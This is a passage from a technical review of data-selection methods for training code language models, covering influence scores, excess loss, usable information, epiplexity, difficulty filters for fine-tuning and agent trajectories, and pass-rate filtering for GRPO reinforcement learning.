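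This seems to conflict with phi-1 and SmolLM2, whose developers improved their models by filtering for educational value. One explanation is that a filter changes millions of training steps, and the benefits of a consistent style may build up over many steps without being visible in one. Another is that up to 90% of the files in Xing and colleagues' sample had a rating of 1 or 2, so the averages for higher ratings are based on relatively few files. The conflict is a reason to be cautious about both one-step influence and educational ratings, since only a full training run can settle which of them selects better data.

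### Predicting influence instead of measuring it

Measuring influence directly is impractical for a large corpus. Yu and colleagues needed about 2.5 seconds per example for a 1-billion-parameter model on one GPU. At that speed, scoring the 486 million Python files that OpenCoder's developers started with would take about 38 years, and the scores would be out of date long before the scoring finished.

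Xing and colleagues therefore tried the MATES approach on code. They measured the influence of 20,000 files, trained the small text model RoBERTa-Base to predict the scores, and used its predictions to choose the next 20 billion training tokens. They repeated this until the code model had been trained on 100 billion tokens. This time they compared the result with random selection, and the selected data gave no clear advantage.

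The predictions were too inaccurate. Their rank correlation with measured influence never exceeded 0.1624, and using 80,000 measured files at the end of training gave only 0.1634. If the scores follow a bell curve, a developer with perfect predictions could select the half of the files whose average influence is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.16, the selected half would average only about 0.13 standard deviations above the mean.

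Conflicting targets may explain part of the difference from web text. MATES predicted influence on a single word-prediction task, while Xing and colleagues used seven targets that often gave conflicting scores. Most of their scores were also close to zero, and Yu and colleagues found that predictions tend to be more accurate when scores are more spread out. These results therefore don't prove that influence on code is inherently unpredictable. A larger predictor trained on code, with a single target, would be a fairer test.

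For smaller datasets, developers can measure each example's influence directly instead of predicting it. Each measurement takes 2.5 seconds, so 20,000 candidates take 14 hours on one processor. The 3 million fine-tuning pairs in *Seed-Coder* would take 87 days on one processor, or less than a day on 100. Larger models would take longer. Xing and colleagues suggest measuring influence directly for fine-tuning or for choosing a small set of seed files.

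### Excess loss over a reference model

Another approach compares the current model with a reference model that has already learned from good or relevant data:

excess loss(x) = ℓ(x | current model) − ℓ(x | reference model)

High excess loss means that the current model's loss on x is much higher than the reference model's, so the current model can probably still learn something from x. Comparing two models' losses is an old idea in language modeling. Axelrod (2017), in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, describes an earlier version, Moore–Lewis selection, as very effective and needing little compute, but notes that the sentences it selects may not cover everything in the target.

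Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, showed how the difference relates to usefulness. Let T be the data the model has already seen and R a held-out set that represents the target. For an ideal learner, Bayes' rule gives

log p(R | T, x) − log p(R | T) = log p(x | T, R) − log p(x | T)

The left side is how much training on x improves predictions of R, and the right side is how much training on R improves predictions of x. The right side equals the loss on x of a model trained on T minus the loss on x of a model trained on both T and R, so a developer can estimate the benefit of x without training on it.

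Real models aren't ideal learners, so the method, RHO-LOSS, needs three approximations. It uses ordinary training, trains the reference model on R alone, and makes that model smaller than the main one. On a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabeled, RHO-LOSS matched the accuracy of random selection in one-eighteenth of the training steps. Selecting by high loss alone mostly picked mislabeled examples. The tests covered images and short texts, but not code.

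Selecting examples can reduce the number of training steps but still increase total computing. A scoring pass takes about a third as much computing as a training step, so scoring ten candidates for every one used takes more than three times as much computing as training on the chosen one. Extra machines can do this scoring in parallel, which saves time but not computing.

*Rho-1* (2024) applies excess loss to individual tokens. It trains a reference model on curated text, then trains the main model only on tokens with high excess loss. According to the project page, this raised average accuracy in mathematics by more than 16%, and the model matched ordinary training five to ten times faster. *MuCPT* (2025), developed for text about music, uses a softer variant that reduces the weight of tokens the reference model predicts poorly instead of dropping them.

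Token selection should suit code, because a single file often mixes routine syntax with a few unfamiliar calls. In the `merge_asof` script, nearly all the excess loss might come from the function's name and arguments. Suppose the current model's loss on those tokens is 1.8. If the reference model predicts pandas code well and has a loss of 0.6, the excess loss is 1.2. If the function was missing from the reference model's training data too, its loss may also be 1.8. The excess loss would then be zero, and the method would treat the tokens as noise even though the current model could learn them.

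### Usable information

The mathematician Claude Shannon's classical theory of information ignores how hard information is to extract. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but is useless to a reader without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, therefore measures information relative to a family V of models that a user could actually apply. If X is an input and Y an output, the usable information is

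I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any model in V can reach when predicting Y without X as input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X as input.

Ethayarajh and colleagues extended the idea to single examples in 2022. For a programming task x and its solution y, the pointwise score is the number of bits that reading the task saves in predicting the solution:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | no input)

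If the solution takes 120 bits to predict without the task and 45 bits with it, the score is 75. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the score can be negative when a model does better by ignoring the input. A task description that doesn't match its solution could cause this.

*Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing an input can make its information more usable without adding any. This may explain why rewriting code can help. For example, splitting a tangled program into named functions may make its information more usable to a model that couldn't follow the original.

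A high score means that a model in V can already work out the solution from the task, or could after fine-tuning, which doesn't make the example good to train on. Usable information is therefore closer to measuring how easy an example is than how informative it is. Instruction-following difficulty, a score for fine-tuning data, makes a similar comparison between losses with and without the task.

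### Epiplexity

Usable information requires an input and an output, which raw source files don't have. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead ask how much structure a learner with limited computing can extract from a whole dataset. They consider every program P that can predict the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

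|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. For the best program, P*, the epiplexity is |P*| and the remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. A dataset has high epiplexity if predicting it well requires a long program.

Nobody can search through all such programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Consider three made-up datasets, with the average loss over four successive blocks of one million tokens:

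| Dataset | Loss in blocks 1 to 4 | Area above the final loss (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated boilerplate | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Random digits | 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3 | 0 |
| Varied algorithms | 3.0, 2.2, 1.6, 1.2 | 1.8 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 3.2 |

The model learns the boilerplate almost at once and never learns the digits, so both have a small area. It keeps learning from the algorithms, so the loss keeps falling. Finzi and colleagues similarly compare repetitive code, an algorithm, and configuration files full of randomly generated access keys.

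This estimate needs only a normal training run, but it isn't rigorous. A more careful method takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives values several times smaller, though the two usually rank datasets similarly.

Epiplexity can also depend on the order of the data. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, putting the final board before the moves made the games harder to predict but raised epiplexity. The model trained this way was also better at judging who was ahead in a position. In this case, higher training loss went with more transferable knowledge because the extra difficulty came from structure the model could learn.

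Epiplexity doesn't depend on the target task. A corpus of varied graphics code could have high epiplexity and still do little for a model meant to write database queries, and Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. Epiplexity also applies to datasets, so it can't rank individual files.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested whether epiplexity predicts which data is useful. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of five sources, one of them GitHub. The correlation between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven language tasks was 0.88, but five data points are very little evidence.

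They then adjusted the mix of 30 sources during training to increase epiplexity. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for an earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection. The gain was small but consistent over three runs, and none of the tasks involved writing code.

### Random constants and boilerplate

A table of random digits and a standard licence header are useful test cases, because neither has much to teach a model that already knows the header:

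| Measure | Random digits | Familiar boilerplate | Whose ability it depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 10 (high) | Close to 1 (low) | The scoring model | One pass per file |
| Influence score | Around zero or slightly negative | Around zero | The current model | One training step per file, plus a pass over the target examples |
| Excess loss | Around zero | Around zero | The current and reference models | Training a reference model, plus two passes per file |
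| Usable information | Around zero | Around zero | The chosen family of models | Usually two fine-tuned models, one without inputs |
| Epiplexity | Around zero | Low | A learner with a fixed computing budget | A training run per dataset |

Perplexity gives the two cases opposite scores, so any rule that selects files from one end of the scale keeps one kind of useless file. Su and colleagues saw both failures when they trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to generate training text for a copy of itself. Rewarding it for low perplexity produced highly repetitive text. Rewarding it for how much the copy learned from only the current batch pushed its output toward noise. A reward based on epiplexity, which also counted progress on earlier batches, avoided both problems.

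The other measures can still fail on constants that only look random. Many projects include the same table of 256 numbers for CRC-32, a method of detecting errors in files. A short program can generate the table, but a model that can't carry out the calculation has to memorize it. If the reference model has memorized the table and the current model hasn't, excess loss will be high, although the table is useless for most other tasks. The influence score would be near zero unless the target examples contained similar numbers.

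Usable information fails in a different way, by scoring some examples highly for skills the model already has. Suppose a task gives 1,000 random digits and requires a Python list containing them. The digits take about 3,322 bits to predict without the task, but a model that sees the task only has to copy them. The example therefore gets an enormous score, even though almost any code model can already copy digits into a list.

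## Selecting harder examples for supervised fine-tuning

Developers who score every task-solution pair in a fine-tuning dataset often keep the hardest pairs, reasoning that a model learns little from a task it can already solve. But hard tasks also tend to have longer solutions, and more of their solutions are wrong. A set of hard examples therefore differs from a random set in several ways, and developers can't tell from a better benchmark score which difference helped.

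### Three measures of difficulty

The simplest way to measure difficulty is to have a language model rate how hard each task is. This takes little compute and doesn't require a solution, but the rating reflects the judging model's opinion rather than the abilities of the model that will train on the task.

Another measure of difficulty is the length of a teacher model's answer. Developers have the teacher attempt every task, then keep the tasks with the longest answers, assuming that harder problems take more steps. But an answer can also be long because the task asks for a lot of routine code.

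Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) uses the losses of a model, normally the one to be trained. It compares the average loss on answer a when the model has read task t with the loss on the same answer alone:

IFD = ℓ(a | t) / ℓ(a)

Suppose the loss on the answer alone is 1.2. If including the task lowers the loss to 0.6, the IFD is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The task helps a lot, so the model already connects this request with this kind of program. If the loss falls only to 1.1, the IFD is 1.1/1.2 ≈ 0.92. The task hardly helps, which may mean that the model can't yet turn the request into code. Developers who select by IFD keep the examples with high scores.

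Lv, Xia and Huang (2025), in *Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation*, divide perplexities instead of losses. Since perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, their ratio equals e^(ℓ(a | t) − ℓ(a)) and depends on the difference between the two losses. The two versions can rank examples differently:

| Answer | Loss with the task | Loss alone | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
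|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task helps a lot | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| The task hardly helps | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Familiar boilerplate | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Random digits that the task doesn't give | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show a weakness of IFD. The model has almost nothing to learn from either answer, but both score as very difficult because seeing the task doesn't make them easier to predict. An answer that belongs to a different task would also score high.

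The perplexity version of IFD is closely related to pointwise usable information. If the same model supplies both losses, −log₂ IFD is the drop in loss, in bits per token, when the model is given the task. Selecting for high IFD therefore selects for low usable information. The drop is 0.87 bits in the first row and 0.14 in the second.

IFD also tends to favor long answers. The first few lines of a program often indicate the task, so including the task in the prompt does little to improve the prediction of later lines. Suppose the loss with the task is 0.6 throughout, while the loss without it is 1.2 for the first 50 tokens and 0.65 after that. A 50-token answer then has an IFD of 0.5 and a 500-token answer has an IFD of 0.85, even though the model predicts both equally well when given the task.

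### Combining difficulty with variety and quality

Lv and colleagues tested IFD on two synthetic datasets of programming tasks with solutions, OSS-Instruct (about 75,000 examples) and Evol-Instruct (about 78,000). ChatGPT wrote the first from snippets of open-source code and the second by repeatedly making existing tasks more complex. The researchers grouped each dataset into 10 clusters of similar tasks and kept the same share of each cluster, choosing the examples with the highest IFD. Clustering keeps the selection from concentrating on a few high-scoring topics.

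They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 40% of OSS-Instruct and CodeLlama-7B on 30% of Evol-Instruct, with these results:

| Examples used | DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval (%) | DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP (%) | CodeLlama, HumanEval (%) | CodeLlama, MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2 | 75.9 | 53.3 | 60.7 |
| Random | 62.2 | 75.7 | 49.4 | 60.2 |
| Highest IFD overall | 62.8 | 74.7 | 53.0 | 59.4 |
| Clusters without IFD | 62.2 | 72.9 | 51.2 | 59.9 |
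| Highest IFD in each cluster | 68.3 | 75.9 | 53.7 | 61.7 |

The combined method did best, but the evidence that selecting harder examples helps on its own is weak. DeepSeek-Coder solved 10 more of HumanEval's 164 problems with the combined method than with random selection. With IFD alone, it solved only one more, and it did worse than with random selection on MBPP. CodeLlama, however, solved seven more HumanEval problems with the combined method and six more with IFD alone. Each model made one attempt per problem, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

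Models trained on the selected data scored about the same as models trained on all of it. Averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions, DeepSeek-Coder scored 66.9% with the selected 40% of OSS-Instruct and 66.1% with the full set. CodeLlama scored 52.7% with the selected 40% of Evol-Instruct and 52.9% with the full set. Lv and colleagues chose how much data to keep by trying several shares on the test benchmarks, which favors their method. Still, the results suggest that much of this synthetic data is redundant, since training on even a random 40% lowered the score by only 3 points on HumanEval and barely changed it on MBPP.

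The researchers gave all subsets of a dataset the same number of examples but did not equalize their token counts. If high-IFD answers are longer, the selected subsets also contained more text, so these experiments can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of length.

Hard tasks often come with poor answers, so in *LASER*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) multiply a difficulty score by a quality score. To measure difficulty, they collected 18 language models' results on about 20,000 tasks and adjusted for each model's average performance. They removed tasks that every model failed, since these probably contained errors, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the difficulty of new tasks.

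For code, the quality score comes from a reviewing model that judges whether the answer is correct and then writes an improved version. The score is higher when the model changes fewer lines, and it is halved if the model judges the original incorrect. On 1,000 programs with known test results, this reviewing approach was 70% accurate, so many faulty programs would still get through.

Difficulty and quality had a correlation of −0.38 in the coding data, so selecting only for difficulty tends to bring in worse answers. Multiplying the two scores penalizes examples that are high on one and low on the other. An example with a difficulty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2 scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.25.

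But ranking by this product alone was only marginally better than random selection, and worse than ranking by either score alone. The full method also fixes the share of each kind of task, groups similar tasks into as many clusters as it needs examples, and takes the highest-scoring example from each cluster. It discards clusters whose best example scores poorly.

Mirza and colleagues selected 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and fine-tuned five models of 1.7 to 10 billion parameters. On average, the selected examples gave better results than random examples or those with the longest answers. They also gave better results than the whole pool for all but the smallest model. The longest answers probably supplied the most training text, so extra text alone is unlikely to explain the advantage. Only two of the benchmarks involved writing code, so most of the evidence concerns other tasks.

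### A controlled test of question filters

The OpenThoughts project tested difficulty filters for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of their data preparation at a time. For each variant, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 questions with answers, then tested it on three code, three mathematics and two science benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in most experiments.

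The first comparison was among 27 sources of code questions. The best source gave an average score of 38.8% across the eight benchmarks, and the weakest gave 21.6%. The two best sources were code-golf puzzles, in which people compete to write the shortest program, and a collection of contest problems. Mixing these two worked better than using one, but adding more sources lowered the score.

The researchers then compared ways of choosing questions from these two sources. In one, they asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest questions. In another, they had a language model answer each question and kept the questions with the longest answers. Other filters used fastText, a text classifier, or distances between embeddings.

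Guha and colleagues report that selecting code questions by judged difficulty gave the best overall average, 6% higher than random selection. Selecting by answer length worked best for mathematics and science questions. In all three subjects, filters based on language models beat those based on fastText or embeddings.

That gain looks smaller when compared with the previous stage, in which the researchers had already trained a model on a random sample from the same two sources:

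| Code questions used for training | All benchmarks (%) | Code (%) | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 41.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 | 42.1 |
| Hardest questions | 43.0 | 27.7 | 56.0 | 46.4 |

Choosing the hardest code questions raised the code score by only 0.4 points, about one standard error, but raised the science score by 4.3 points. The filter that ranked third overall reached 28.8% on code. Guha and colleagues chose the winning filter by its average score over all subjects, so a developer who cared only about programming might have chosen another.

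The gain appears mostly in science, so it is easier to explain by better general reasoning than by better programming. Longer answers may also have contributed, because DeepSeek-R1 probably wrote more for the harder questions and the experiment fixed the number of examples but not the number of tokens.

A later experiment on mathematics questions counts against the idea that extra tokens caused most of the improvement. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and kept half of them. Keeping the shortest half gave an average of 41.1%, compared with 41.6% for a random half. The difference is within the margin of error, so shortening answers did little harm when the pool of questions stayed the same. For code, a fastText classifier was the best answer filter, but filtering did not clearly beat keeping all the answers in any subject.

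### Hard tasks for coding agents

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) extended the project to agents. Each training example pairs a task with a trajectory, a record of the commands a teacher agent ran while working on the task and their results. For each variant, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 trajectories. They tested it on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified and on two sets of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the easier-to-run TBLite, with three attempts per task.

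Again, the source mattered far more than the difficulty filter. The 95 sources had average scores ranging from 2.0% to 18.8%. The best source, SWE-smith, consists of synthetic software issues and gave 32.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Questions from a help site for computer users gave 13.3% on that benchmark but the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Tasks from the contest site Codeforces gave 3.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Contest problems can be very hard, but solving them involves little of the file editing and command-line work that these benchmarks test.

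Having a language model rewrite the tasks to make them harder did not help either. The average fell from 15.6% to 12.3%, and the SWE-bench score from 20.7% to 10.7%. Adding constraints raised the SWE-bench score to 24.3% but lowered the other two scores. None of the rewriting methods reliably beat the original tasks.

Selecting existing tasks worked better. The researchers had GPT-5 answer each task and compared the tasks with the longest and shortest answers. They also tested AskLLM, which relies on a language model's judgment of each task, and a filter for varied embeddings:

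| Tasks kept | SWE-bench Verified (%) | TBLite (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest GPT-5 answers | 22.7 | 19.5 | 10.1 | 17.4 |
| Shortest GPT-5 answers | 21.3 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| AskLLM | 20.7 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| Varied embeddings | 20.0 | 16.4 | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Random | 19.7 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 14.1 |

Raoof and colleagues attribute the result in the first row to the difficulty of the tasks. But if longer answers identify harder tasks and harder tasks teach more, selecting the shortest answers should give worse results than random selection, and it gave better ones. Each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points from repeated testing alone, so chance may explain both the lead of the shortest answers over random selection and the gap between the longest and shortest answers. The lead of the longest answers over random selection is more convincing.

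### Longer examples at equal cost

Raoof and colleagues also selected trajectories by length, keeping only those with at least five turns, where each turn is one exchange between the agent and its computer. For the same number of examples, the filtered set had about 45% more training tokens than a randomly selected set. To remove that advantage, they limited both sets to about 145 million tokens, or 9,859 filtered trajectories and 14,470 random ones.

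The model trained on the filtered set still did better, averaging 18.0% compared with 14.5%. It scored 5.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 3.8 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the difference on TBLite was within the noise. Extra tokens therefore can't explain the result. The improvement could come from harder tasks or from longer trajectories, which give the model more practice in reading a command's output and deciding what to do next, as the benchmarks require.

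Length can also be a sign of failure. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that unsuccessful runs of one program-repair agent averaged 40 iterations, compared with 22 for successful runs. The difference was smaller for a second agent, and a third had similar averages for both. Always preferring the longest runs could therefore add many failed attempts to a dataset. A minimum of five turns mostly avoids this, because it removes very short runs without favoring a 40-turn run over a 20-turn one.

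Evidence from general reasoning data is mixed. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports large gains from keeping only the longest worked answers in a large, noisy collection, but longer answers also mean more training text per example. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites one study in which reasoning length mattered more than problem difficulty, and another in which accuracy rose with length and then fell. In the second study, the best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

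In code completion, difficulty is easier to separate from length. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) includes plausible but wrong completions in its training data for filling in missing code, and measures difficulty by how often a checker mistakes these for correct code. It compares easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 examples each, with the same mix of languages and error types. Fine-tuned on these sets, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen code model produced exactly the right completion in 32.7%, 37.4% and 37.7% of test cases, respectively.

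Most of the benefit thus came from avoiding easy examples, and going from medium to hard added almost nothing. Import statements showed the largest gain, 8 points from easy to hard. With about 16,600 examples per set, all three results were within a point of one another. These results are the clearest sign that difficulty itself can help a code model, but the training used wrong completions, unlike ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* likewise finds that no level of difficulty is best for every dataset size.

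### Giving harder examples more weight

Developers can favor hard tasks without discarding the others. For their final dataset of 100,000 trajectories, Raoof and colleagues gave each distinct task at least one trajectory and distributed the rest by the length of a small GPT-5 model's answer, so tasks with longer answers appeared more often. They introduced this weighting together with rewritten versions of one source's tasks, so the weighting's separate effect is unclear.

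SFTProbe, introduced in *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), combines filtering with weighting. It aims to find hard problems before a teacher writes full answers to them, since long reasoning takes a lot of compute to generate. The teacher writes only the first 100 tokens of each answer, which typically restate the problem. SFTProbe then measures the loss of the student, the model to be trained, on those tokens.

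The student's ordinary loss was a poor guide to difficulty. SFTProbe therefore shifts the student's parameters in a random direction before measuring loss, stopping at the inflection point of the rising loss curve. After this shift, problems that a language model had labeled hard had clearly higher losses than those it had labeled easy.

Within each source, the method divides the problems into two clusters by this score and drops the easier one. It then allocates a budget of N examples among the sources. If d̄ₛ is the average difficulty of the problems left in source s, that source receives

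Nₛ = N · exp(d̄ₛ) / Σᵣ exp(d̄ᵣ)

where the sum covers all the sources. With 1,000 examples and two sources whose average difficulties are 1.0 and 1.5, the easier source supplies 378 examples and the harder one 622. SFTProbe also chooses varied problems within each source, by grouping those on which several shifted copies of the student have similar losses. Only then does the teacher write the full answers.

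In mathematics, a model trained on 5,000 of these examples matched one trained on 89,000 from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, and the whole process took 53 times less computation. Part of this advantage may come from the teacher model. Jin and colleagues used QwQ-32B, which Guha and colleagues had found to be a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote the older answers. The two datasets also differ in both difficulty and variety, so the comparison doesn't show how much dropping the easy problems contributed.

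The score doesn't depend on the length of the full answer, which removes one source of bias, although harder problems may still have longer answers. The main experiments cover medicine, mathematics and physics, not code. The method might also work on reasoning about programming problems, which also tends to begin by restating the problem. But many code datasets contain only the finished program, whose first 100 tokens may be little more than imports and a function header.

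## Choosing problems for reinforcement learning by pass rate

In reinforcement learning with tests, developers can measure a problem's difficulty by its pass rate, the fraction of the model's own attempts that pass, so they don't need a judge's rating or the length of a teacher's answer. The pass rate also determines how often the training algorithm can learn anything from the problem. Selecting problems by difficulty is therefore better justified here than in supervised fine-tuning.

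### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, a training step works as follows:

1. The model writes n solutions to the same problem. DeepSeek used 64, while many later experiments use 8 or 16.
2. The software runs each program and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.
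3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The update makes every token of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Larger advantages have more effect.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.463, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.463 = 1.62 and each failing one has −0.25/0.463 = −0.54. The update moves the model strongly toward the two working programs and weakly away from the other six.

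If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the average of 1, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail. In either case, the tests provide no gradient, and the computing time spent on the eight programs is wasted.

### The chance of a mixed group

Let p be the model's pass rate on a problem. A reward r is either 0 or 1, so r² = r, and the variance of the reward is

Var(r) = E[r²] − E[r]² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

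The value of p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01.

If the attempts are independent, all n pass with probability pⁿ and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one pass and one failure, is therefore

P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Pass rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
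|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% or 80% | 59% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

The variance and the chance of a mixed group measure different things. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, show that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the squared advantages in any mixed group add up to n − 1:

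| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Sum of squares | Sum of squares without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 7 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 7 | 2 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In standard GRPO, a problem's difficulty affects how often it produces a gradient, but not the total size of the advantages when it does. Some versions, such as the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. With n samples and a pass rate of p, the expected sum of squared advantages is then (n − 1)p(1 − p), so evenly split groups also get more weight.

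The division also gives rare successes extra weight. A program that is the only one in its group to pass has an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.94 when half the group passes. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) further increases this weight for correct answers to hard mathematics problems.

### What the formulas imply for selection

Problems with middling pass rates give the most mixed groups, which contain both passing and failing attempts, for the same computing time. *DRIFT* (2026) applies full-strength GRPO updates only to problems with pass rates between 20% and 80%, where at least 83% of groups of eight attempts are mixed.

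Ignoring pass rate wastes the most time with coding agents, because each attempt is a long working session. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 15 minutes per attempt. At that speed, a task with a 50% pass rate takes about two hours of agent time to produce a group of eight attempts that includes both passes and failures, while a task with a 1% pass rate takes about 26 hours.

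More attempts per problem mainly help with very hard and very easy problems. ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* increased the number of attempts from 16 to 32. This would have raised the chance of a mixed group, one with both passing and failing attempts, from 15% to 28% for a problem with a 1% pass rate, but would have barely changed it for a problem with a 50% pass rate.

Developers can also vary the number of attempts per problem. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of 12 attempts for a hard problem and 4 for a moderate one, instead of 8 each. If their pass rates are 5% and 50%, the hard problem's chance of a mixed group (one with both passes and failures) rises from 34% to 46%, and the moderate one's falls from 99% to 88%. In this example, the change gives the hard problem more influence on training, but the expected number of mixed groups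 from the same 16 attempts stays at about 1.33.

A problem's value also changes as the model learns, so a filter based on pass rates goes out of date during training. If training raises the pass rate on a problem from 30% to 90%, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures falls from 94% to 57%. Du and colleagues saw this in a fixed set of tasks that their agent attempted in three passes. With the OpenHands harness, the share of groups with no variation rose from 44.7% to 51.4%, because the agent came to solve more tasks on every attempt. With OpenCode, the share stayed at about 43%, because newly solvable tasks replaced the ones that had become too easy.

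### Filtering before training

The simplest filter uses a proxy model's pass rates, which developers can sometimes get without running anything. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, trained a code model with a method called TraFL. One of their data sources, AceCode-89K, has about 89,000 problems and includes records of CodeLlama's attempts. They removed problems that CodeLlama always or never solved and kept 11,937 on which its results varied substantially.

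For a second source, KodCode, they had records from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They used the records of whichever model was weaker on average, kept the problems on which its results varied most, and then chose the ones with lower pass rates. That left 2,695 of about 10,000 problems.

A proxy's pass rate can be far from that of the model being trained. TraFL uses five attempts per problem, so a problem with a 50% pass rate gives both passes and failures 94% of the time. If the trained model is stronger than CodeLlama and has a 95% pass rate on that problem, this happens only 23% of the time. Ahmadi and colleagues compared TraFL with rival training methods that used different data, so their results don't show how much the filter helped.

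Du and colleagues tested a similar filter. They began with 21,681 software-repair tasks that had passed earlier checks. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted each task four times, and they kept the 2,699 tasks that it solved one, two or three times. The model never solved 72.7% of the unscreened tasks and always solved 13.4%.

They then trained the same agent on different sets of 951 tasks. It averaged 67.1% on held-out tasks after the early part of training when its tasks came from the whole selected band, but finished where it had started when they were a random sample of the unscreened tasks. Based on the screening figures, only about 130 tasks in that sample would have had mixed results, so most attempts at the others were probably wasted. The result shows that removing tasks that produce no gradient helps, but it doesn't show that harder tasks are better.

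The choice of tasks within the band had a smaller effect. When the researchers split the band into two halves by difficulty, training on one half matched the whole band's score of 67.0%, and training on the other reached 64.0%.

Four attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. A task that the proxy solves 5% of the time has a 19% chance of being kept, and one it solves half the time has a 13% chance of being removed. This noise, along with the difference between the proxy and the trained model, helps explain why 44.7% of groups had no variation even in the first pass through the selected tasks.

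### Filtering during training

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids the proxy by checking the results of the model being trained at every step. In its dynamic sampling, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem in a batch. The algorithm discards problems where every attempt passed or every attempt failed, then draws more until it has 512 problems with mixed results.

Dynamic sampling, the last of several changes the DAPO team made to GRPO, raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 42% to 50%. The method still uses computing time on every group it discards. The team argues that this need not slow training much, because a few very long answers usually determine how long a batch takes.

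In a smaller mathematics experiment by Sha and colleagues, DAPO generated 8,256 answers to get the 3,840 it trained on. The model trained with DAPO scored 60.5% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 54.5% for one trained on a uniform random sample of problems. Some of the gain may come from extra computing, because DAPO generated more than twice as many answers per step as uniform sampling.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling took more computation but did not improve accuracy. Its explanation is that the method can discard correct answers and leave only worse ones to compare. DAPO discards whole groups rather than single answers, so this experiment may have tested a different version of the method.

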